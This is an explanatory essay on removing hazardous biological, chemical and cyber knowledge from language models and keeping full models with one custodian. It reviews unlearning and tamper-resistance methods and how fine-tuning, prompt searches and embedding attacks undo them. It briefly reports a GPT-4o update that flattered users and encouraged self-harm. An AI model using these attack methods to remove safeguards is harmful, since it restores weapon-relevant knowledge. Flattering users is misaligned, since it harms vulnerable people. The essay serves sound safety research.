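# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models as a basis for narrow custody

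## Releasing a reduced model while one custodian keeps the full one

Some of what large language models learn from their training text could help a person build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Developers usually deal with this by training a model to decline dangerous requests or by adding filters. Another approach is to remove the knowledge. The developer then has a reduced version of the model, which anyone may download and change, and a full version that still has the hazardous knowledge. Under the proposal, a single custodian holds every full version and has no other mandate.

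A company might train a general-purpose model, remove its knowledge of how to reconstruct dangerous viruses, test the result and publish it. Hospitals, software firms and students can then use the published model without asking permission. The full version goes to the custodian, which runs it on its own secured computers. Vaccine researchers with the right credentials can send it questions and read the answers, but they never receive a copy, and the company deletes its own copy. However, if the company kept papers on these viruses out of the training data from the start, no full version exists, and somebody has to train one with the papers included. The custodian then needs either the means to train models or a contractor it can watch closely.

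### The case for a single holder

The security argument begins with weapons that cost far less to use than to defend against. The post *would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced AI could make such weapons cheap. The cost of training an advanced system also falls over time, so the longer the ability spreads, the more people have it and the more intrusive later enforcement becomes. A defender has to cover every route of attack, whereas an attacker can pick the least protected one or start two pandemics at once. The post concludes that the ability must stay with very few holders from early on, and that most other AI can then develop freely. It acknowledges that everyone else would live at the mercy of the holders. The conclusion depends on defence failing, so a monopoly adds much less security where screening of DNA orders or quick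 patching of software works.

Supporters of a single holder have a practical reason to keep its mandate narrow, because a holder with less has less to guard and gives fewer hospitals and businesses cause to fight it. Critics want the same limit because they distrust the holder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could steer AI by controlling chips, warns that centralised AI could end up monopolised by an oppressive or illegitimate government. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI for surveillance and control and an "absent Leviathan" that loses legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI.

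How narrow a monopoly can be depends on whether it is defined by computing or by hazardous knowledge. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international institution the sole right to develop advanced AI and banning all other training runs worldwide above a set amount of computing. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Narrow AI systems would stay unrestricted, but the ban would cover any large general model, even one with no knowledge of weapons. The proposal would lower the limit over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the monopoly would cover more and more models. Restricting only hazardous knowledge would leave large general models available to everyone. Whether that knowledge can be restricted separately is a technical question about how models acquire knowledge.

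### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the program goes through trillions of words and word fragments, predicting each one from those before it and adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any style, including that of a virology paper, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, teaches it to do both, and can also add a language, a manner of speaking or a subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,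 point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

A developer that keeps a model's weights and sells access over the internet can monitor, correct or withdraw the model at any time. If it releases the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases of 2025. In April the company updated its GPT-4o model, but went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month, because copies would remain even if the company stopped offering the file. Users also fine-tune, merge, compress and re-upload released models, and according to *A Multi-Tiered AI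 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, safety tests of the original do not carry over to these derivatives.

The risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what knowledge they contain. A model that refuses a question about making a virus more transmissible may well contain the answer, because its developer has only fine-tuned it to refuse, and more fine-tuning can reverse that. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that the sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose safeguards have been removed.

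A model that has unlearned the subject first learned it in pretraining, and its developer then changed the weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the knowledge is gone or only difficult to reach. Wybitul (2025) notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that many unlearning methods only mask it.

If a developer filters a hazardous subject out of the training data, the model should have no knowledge of it to uncover, unless it can work the answer out from harmless texts. Casper and colleagues list that possibility among the open problems. Someone with the right texts can still teach the model the subject.

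### Durability, selectivity and exclusivity

Durability is one of three conditions the arrangement has to meet. It means that the reduced version stays reduced when someone who has the weights tries to change it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the useful measure of durability is how much data, computing and money it takes to bring the reduced version back to the level of the full one. The upper limit is roughly what it would take to teach the subject to a model that was never trained on it.

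Removal is selective if it takes out the model's knowledge of the forget domain (the subject it should not know) without making the model worse on the retain domain (everything it should still know). The two domains are hard to separate because the same fact often belongs to both. Wybitul's example is the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system.

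Exclusivity means that nobody except the custodian has a full version, whether by stealing one, training one or downloading one that another developer released.

Suppose a public laboratory keeps the full version of a model, and a firm publishes a reduced version without knowledge of dangerous influenza strains. If the removal is not durable, a group could download the reduced model, fine-tune it over a weekend on a few hundred published papers, and restore the missing knowledge for the price of a laptop. The laboratory would then be guarding something that people can make at home. If the removal is durable but not selective, the reduced model would also give poor answers about ordinary flu vaccines. Hospitals would apply to the laboratory for the full version, and within a year the laboratory would be running much of the country's medical AI, even though nobody had decided to widen its mandate.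 If the removal is durable and harms nothing else, but a firm abroad publishes an unfiltered model of the same quality, the removal would protect nobody because the group could download the unfiltered model instead.

Something close to that last case has already happened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, compares two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July the Chinese company DeepSeek had an openly downloadable model, R1, that scored higher on aggregate benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, but the comparison does show that one developer's restraint does not prevent another from releasing a capable model openly.

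### Where the parts of the proposal come from

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, come closest to the whole arrangement. They proposed that developers remove hazardous knowledge from the model they serve to ordinary users, and give approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the unrestricted model after checking who they are. Both models would stay on the developer's computers. Li and colleagues say their unlearning method does not prevent relearning once people have a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same division in abstract form. Users who pass a review reach a model with some capability X through a separate, secured connection, and everyone else gets a model without X.

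Wybitul also considered separate models and found them robust, since an attacker cannot extract knowledge that is absent from the model, but objected to the cost, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. The number of variants depends on how many subjects are controlled separately. Five subjects, each with its own clearance, give 32 combinations, while a single subject gives two. A narrow mandate therefore makes the arrangement cheaper as well as less threatening.

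Companies already limit who can use their models' full capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two strongest products as the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to all customers, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Fable's weights still contain the hazardous knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers detect risky requests and redirect them to a less capable model. Anyone with Fable's weights could run it without the classifiers,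 so publishing the weights would remove that protection.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe that this dependence on closed services limits open release for science and stops organisations with sensitive data from running models on their own machines. Researchers working on open weights are trying to lift these restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the available safeguards, including training-data filtering, tamper-resistant fine-tuning, user checks, staged release, and keeping the riskiest systems closed. The institute's researchers consider data filtering among the most important techniques. Özcan and colleagues propose letting credentialed researchers download some models that are too risky for open release, an arrangement based on medical databases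 such as UK Biobank. That would put full versions on many machines, and exclusivity would depend on the security of every one.

None of these papers proposes the complete scheme, which combines parts of them. The single holder comes from plans such as MAGIC, but here it would control only models with hazardous knowledge rather than all advanced AI.

### Testing with proxy knowledge

Researchers test whether removal has worked by asking about proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts close to the dangerous ones, because a published exam on weapon-making would teach the subject. The WMDP benchmark, by Li and colleagues, is a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as expert virology, which fall between general biology and instructions for a biological weapon. The model should keep the general biology but not the instructions, which the benchmark also leaves out. The questions cover precursors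 to the dangerous knowledge, components of it, or closely related topics. The reasoning is that a model that has lost this middle layer has also lost much of what builds on it.

Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, which they had set aside while writing the public ones. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions before unlearning, and about as badly afterwards. This supports the method, but only within limits, because the private questions came out of the same writing process as the public ones, the check covered only biology, and both models went through the same unlearning procedure.

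Some proxies resemble hazardous knowledge much less closely. El Feghali and colleagues worked with models too small for a direct test of sensitive capabilities, so they used Spanish, instruction-following and invented biographies as stand-ins. Success with these shows that a mechanism can keep one body of learning apart from another, but not whether dangerous virology can be separated from the rest of biology as cleanly as Spanish can from English.

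Even with a close proxy, a low score supports only a modest conclusion about harm. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25 per cent, so a model that scores near that level probably lacks the facts. But Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model can still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon, so a fall in its score need not mean an equal fall in danger. Parts of their biology section also cover material that a low-skilled person can find through routine online searches.

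A model can also score badly and still be useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. Reasoning may also fill gaps that removal leaves. In 2026 Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on a gene therapy task, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. A test of recall could miss such an ability.

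A score also applies only to the model as its developer released it, because a model that fails the proxy questions may pass them after a little retraining. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the test that matters for any open-weight release is whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

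## Unlearning after training and what fine-tuning brings back

Making a reduced version by unlearning takes little compute, because the developer starts from a finished model. Pretraining again without one subject would take roughly as much compute as the first time. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, needed only 32.5 minutes on a single graphics processor to suppress a hazardous subject in a model with eight billion parameters.

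Researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy by deleting particular records, such as one person's details. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) still consider privacy its most viable use in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, because the material is specific and identifiable. A subject like virology, by contrast, is spread over thousands of texts and overlaps with harmless biology.

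### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark in 2024 together with an unlearning method, and later researchers have used both for comparison. The published benchmark has 3,668 questions, 408 of them on chemistry and the rest on biology and cybersecurity. An early version, with 4,157 questions, cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues tried unlearning only on biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure that, for chemistry, the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

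Their method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on the inside of the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from that list. RMU retrains the model so that the activations for hazardous text become useless at one chosen layer. The developer supplies forget text, such as virology papers, and retain text, such as encyclopedia articles. Training then lowers the following quantity, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes in the same two parts:

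loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget text + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain text

Here h(x) stands for the activations when the model in training reads a text x, and h₀(x) for those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and the number c sets how far along it the activations should go. The double bars measure distance. The first part shrinks as the activations for a virology paper approach the point c·u, which has nothing to do with virology, so the later layers receive nothing they could turn into an answer. The second part is small when the activations for ordinary text stay close to those of the original model. A low value of the weight α makes the model lose more knowledge of all subjects, while a high value leaves more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

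Li and colleagues first reported results for an earlier form of the method, called CUT, which had the same two parts but a different target. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one calling it a novice at a hazardous topic and one calling it an expert. They then pushed the activations for forget text in the direction from expert to novice. The forget text for biology came from research papers that the benchmark questions were based on. They used Wikipedia articles as retain text because training on text closer to the forget domain tended to restore the removed knowledge.

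With this version, the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 on cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The larger Yi-34B fell from 76.3 to 30.9 on biology and lost about four points on MMLU. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced Zephyr's biology score left it at 45.2 per cent and lowered its MMLU score by more than this version did.

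The MMLU average hid the loss of some harmless knowledge. Zephyr's scores held up in college biology and computer science but dropped steeply in virology and computer security, and the loss extended to introductory material. A hospital laboratory or a company's security team would soon notice and have reason to ask the custodian for the full version.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the unlearned models might still hold. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers then ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps, more than seven hours of computing, the unlearned version still produced gibberish.

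Neither test changes the weights, though anyone who downloads the model can. Even for closed models, the tests were less reassuring than they looked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that other researchers have since used hand-written prompts to get harmful information out of RMU models, although probes still fail on them.

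### Restoring some facts to look for others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from the weights or only hides them. They divided the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and applied unlearning to both. They then fine-tuned the model on T alone and asked it about V, because if they had fine-tuned it on V too, it might simply have learned those facts afresh.

This works only if the facts are independent. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their years. Relearning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model gets the Pac-Man date right after fine-tuning on other events, the date must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning on T can bring it out because the unlearning suppressed both groups of facts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one group tends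 to undo it for the other.

Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the model's weights after unlearning and the correct answer, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the fact would have the same weights, apart from the random variation of any training run. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V to estimate the mutual information. High accuracy shows that the information is still there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone, since a different attack might have found it.

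Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which trains the model to predict forget text badly and retain text well; and training on wrong answers. The forget sets included the dates, groups of MMLU subjects, and questions from WMDP. Several WMDP questions can depend on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger filtered 3,260 of them down to 785, then fine-tuned on 628 and tested on the other 157. The main results include only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on retain questions by at most 5 per cent.

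They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T

The original model goes through the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods on the dates, MMLU and WMDP. Lucky guesses account for part of that. If the original model gets 64 per cent of four-choice questions right, a model with no knowledge would still score 25 per cent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 56 per cent, so the unlearned model would have regained about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

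Stronger unlearning did not help. On the dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retain questions fell to 25 per cent, and fine-tuning on T still restored high accuracy on the other dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model made-up names and birth years, then applied unlearning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same fine-tuning on T, so these two methods probably removed most of the information. The facts had come back with an earlier version of the dataset, in which a few names appeared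 twice with different birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. Models learn most of their hazardous knowledge in pretraining, so tests on invented facts, which models learn through fine-tuning, can make unlearning look more durable than it is.

The researchers also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the suppressed information. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information remained in the first. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the test quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test might still miss suppressed facts if each were stored in a different place.

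### Newer methods and how long they hold

Two papers from 2026 show how far unlearning has come since RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Deeb and Roger test on Llama 3.1 8B and investigates why most methods fail it.

Their explanation starts from how activations vary across texts. They vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. Dominant components reflect patterns that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning moves the activations mostly along these, and fine-tuning on similar text moves them back. In the experiments, fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along dominant components, and considerably less along minor ones. A simplified mathematical model of training gives the share of the change along one direction that n steps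 of fine-tuning reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·n)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and k is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, then when fine-tuning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2 per cent along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training works mainly on the minor ones. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) and add it to existing methods. One of these, MLP Breaking, targets the blocks in each layer that store much of a model's factual knowledge and changes their output until it no longer resembles the original. Another, CIR, filters the dominant components out of each weight update. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V after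 unlearning and again after fine-tuning on T.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 33.0, then 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 27.0, then 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 32.7, then 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

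Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the accuracy that RMU had removed on cybersecurity and the dates. RMU also did more damage here than CUT did in 2024, lowering the MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5 in the biology run. The combination in the last row did far better, staying close to guessing in biology even after fine-tuning and scoring 64.5 on MMLU. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which other researchers had developed earlier. MCU contributed the last 3.3 points in biology and 5.6 in cybersecurity. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after fine-tuning by less than a point.

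This is the best result so far for unlearning under the Deeb and Roger test, but it depends on the settings. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted two components instead of eight, the biology score after fine-tuning rose to 36.7. Their models had only eight or nine billion parameters. They did not test prompts designed to get around the unlearning, or the recovery that compressing a model can cause. The test is also easier to defend against than a real attack, because the attacker gets only T and not papers on the whole subject.

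Das and Roy designed their method, LOCUS, to change as little of the model as possible. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one of similar form, swap the activations in one part of the network at a time, and measure how much this affects the answer. In the parts with the largest effect, they alter about 1 per cent of the parameters and avoid changes that would affect other abilities.

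To test durability, they fine-tuned several unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model, on 100 biology questions from WMDP that they had kept aside. The original model scored 64.8 per cent on WMDP biology. The versions scored as follows:

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
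| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Change to activations | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

Gradient ascent, the simplest of the four, trains the model to predict the forget text badly. After 25 steps that version had regained 85 per cent of what it had lost, while the LOCUS version had regained 25 per cent. After 100 steps the LOCUS version had regained 76 per cent and was still improving. Das and Roy conclude that LOCUS delays recovery but does not prevent it. The delay adds little to the time an attacker needs. The last stage of LOCUS also runs for 100 training steps and took 11.5 minutes on one processor, so an attacker's 100 steps would probably take about as long. Even before any attack, the LOCUS version scored well above the level expected from guessing.

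LOCUS did better on selectivity. With it, Qwen3-8B kept 95.8 per cent of its score on general tests, compared with 87.4 per cent with gradient ascent. Removing biology barely affected scores on the other hazardous subjects, which fell from 61.7 to 61.2 per cent in cybersecurity and from 59.9 to 59.3 per cent in chemistry. A developer could therefore remove one subject and leave the others in the public version, which suits a custodian with a narrow mandate. However, the general score averages several broad tests, so a loss confined to ordinary virology would hardly change it.

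### Recovery from harmless data

Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge even when the training text is unrelated to the removed subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Deeb and Roger could undo the unlearning of business questions by fine-tuning on other fields such as chemistry. Yoon and colleagues also found that the topic of the text matters less than BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had suggested. In BLUR, harmless text seemed to restore more knowledge the closer its topic was to the removed one, but the sets of texts also differed in size, so the models had trained longer on some than on others. With equal training, most of the difference disappeared. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books.

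Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the fine-tuning sentences mattered more than their topic. They took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, applied unlearning to ten of the authors, and checked whether fine-tuning would make it give their full names again. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained requests for different authors' full names, in the same wording. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set brought back no names, even with long training, while the second set restored them within a few steps.

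The answers to the name questions had all followed the same template, and unlearning had mostly made the template unlikely, with less effect on the names themselves. Fine-tuning on any data with that template made it likely again, and the names came back too. The remedy was to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names no longer returned, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. But the authors were invented, and the model had learned about them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also saw unlearning work on knowledge learned that way. Paraphrasing may be less effective at removing virology that a model learned in pretraining.

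A user could therefore restore hazardous knowledge without meaning to. A clinic might fine-tune a reduced version of a model on its own question-and-answer sheets and restore some of the virology that the developer had suppressed, and it would have no reason to check. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can screen customers' data for dangerous topics, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless data of a similar form is much harder to detect, and that rejecting it would annoy ordinary customers.

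### Retained knowledge, supplied knowledge and the standard of comparison

When an unlearned model recovers, the knowledge can come from its weights or from the test. Deeb and Roger guard against the latter by keeping T and V independent. Das and Roy kept their 100 fine-tuning questions apart from the test questions, but different WMDP questions can rest on the same fact, so some of the rise to 61.0 per cent may be new learning. New learning would not explain why LOCUS recovered more slowly, since every version got the same 100 questions. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, likewise caution that recovery in their test may come from knowledge the test supplies, although they found in a separate check that the unlearned model had kept part of that knowledge.

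Whether the knowledge is hidden or gone matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a reduced version of a model. If it is only hidden, someone who has some of the facts, or just harmless text of the right form, can train the model on them and recover facts they never had. If it is gone, they first have to find the dangerous papers and work out which ones matter, and training the model on those papers gives them less new information.

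Unlearned models are usually compared with a model retrained from scratch without the forget data, and Yoon and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the two behave much alike. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same texts and see how fast each improves. If the retrained model's score rose from 25 to 40 per cent and the unlearned model's from 25 to 60, fifteen points of the unlearned model's gain would be new learning, and the other twenty would come from something the unlearning left behind.

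This comparison also deals with an objection to relearning tests, that a model might learn virology quickly just because it knows the rest of biology, since the retrained model knows the rest of biology too. Deeb and Roger note that without such a baseline, the number of fine-tuning steps cannot show whether the information was hidden or gone. For the invented birthdays, they could use any ordinary model as a baseline because none has seen them. A baseline for virology requires pretraining a second model, and avoiding that expense is the main reason to use unlearning.

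Even a model that meets this standard may recover the removed knowledge by reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of an unlearned model that uses ordinary chemistry to work out a synthesis route its developer had removed. A model retrained without the route could do the same.

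## Safeguards trained to survive modification

Ordinary unlearning accounts only for how a model behaves at the end of training, so two versions that do equally badly on virology questions count as equally good, even if one would pass them again after twenty steps of fine-tuning. A developer can instead simulate the fine-tuning during training, check whether the knowledge returns, and adjust the weights until it does not. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance), which several other groups have since tried to break.

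### How TAR works

TAR begins with a model that has already gone through unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to turn the activations for hazardous text into random noise. Training then runs in two nested loops.

The inner loop simulates an attacker. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. The outer loop checks how the copy now handles such text and changes the starting weights so that the next attempt will go worse. This happens 750 times, with several kinds of simulated attempt. Training lowers the following quantity:

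λ₁ × average over simulated attempts of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. L_TR is low when the fine-tuned copy still can't predict hazardous text. L_retain protects general ability:

L_retain(θ) = average over retain text of [prediction loss + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The other part, as in RMU, keeps the activations for that text close to those of a frozen copy. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and general ability.

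An exact calculation would have to trace how every small change in θ affects all 64 steps that follow, which is impractical with eight billion parameters. TAR approximates it by computing the change that would make the fine-tuned copy worse at hazardous text and applying that change directly to the starting weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When L_TR rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly after the simulated attempt, the attacker's error rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again, so the fine-tuning still worked. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over all possible next words. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

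### The published results

In the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after tests with 28 attacks. In the current version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They report 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP before the attacks and the average after them. The last column gives MMLU scores, excluding subjects related to the removed one.

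| Subject | Original model | RMU | TAR | Other subjects, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2, then 64.9 | 28.1, then 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5, then 46.0 | 28.4, then 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5, then 42.2 | 23.6, then 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The resistance came from the simulated attempts. When Tamirisa and colleagues left them out and kept only the initial unlearning, the average biology score after the attacks was 61.6. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by about ten points. Reducing λ₁ from 4 to 1 recovered most of that loss in the biology model but raised the biology score after the attacks from 35.2 to 39.9.

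Users could still fine-tune the biology model for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. But fine-tuning on text from the domain it was trained to forget tends to ruin the whole model, and Tamirisa and colleagues warn users to keep such text out of their data. A hospital that wanted to train the model on its own laboratory notes would have to remove any virology from them first.

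### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, downloaded the TAR biology model and repeated three of the original attacks, using the original code. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third restored the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. The best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's level.

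Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that explains part of the difference. Their tests had presented the data only in orders already used in the simulated attempts. After fixing the bug, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

Attackers don't need a lucky order either. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a TAR model with the original settings caused a burst of extremely large weight changes at the start. They suspect that this burst, which can wreck the model, provided much of the protection. Slightly different but ordinary settings avoided the burst and reliably restored the knowledge. They estimate that such a run took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly a millionth of the 10²⁴ limit proposed for MAGIC. An authority that watched only for large training runs would therefore not notice it.

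The knowledge had also stayed in the weights. Qi and colleagues restored most of the biology score by fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which should not have taught the model any of the removed material. With the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full replies raised the score from near guessing to above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous text that had slipped into their retain data, and a second release no longer had the problem.

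The second release had trouble with harmless biology instead, often answering questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also did badly in subjects unrelated to biology. It scored 4.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7 to 21.1. Its MMLU score had dropped only from 65.7 to 55.0. Answering a multiple-choice question requires only choosing a letter, so a model can do tolerably well on MMLU when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The safeguard also weakened the model's other defences, and its compliance rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 4.3 to 18.8 per cent.

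### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking preserves general ability much better. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the technique, also known as representation rerouting, mainly as a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. The developer trains the model on harmful and ordinary text together. For harmful text, training turns the activations until they are at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can't build a harmful answer from them. For ordinary text, training keeps the activations where they were. RMU moves the activations for hazardous text to one fixed point, whereas circuit breaking only requires them to leave their original direction.

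Circuit breaking involves no simulated fine-tuning, so there is little reason to expect it to survive real fine-tuning. Its resistance to manipulated inputs is also limited. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defence in every case by altering the numbers into which a model converts its prompt, which requires access to the weights.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared circuit breaking, TAR and six other ways of removing biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tried five attacks that use only prompts and six that change the weights or activations. To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated a score:

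unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

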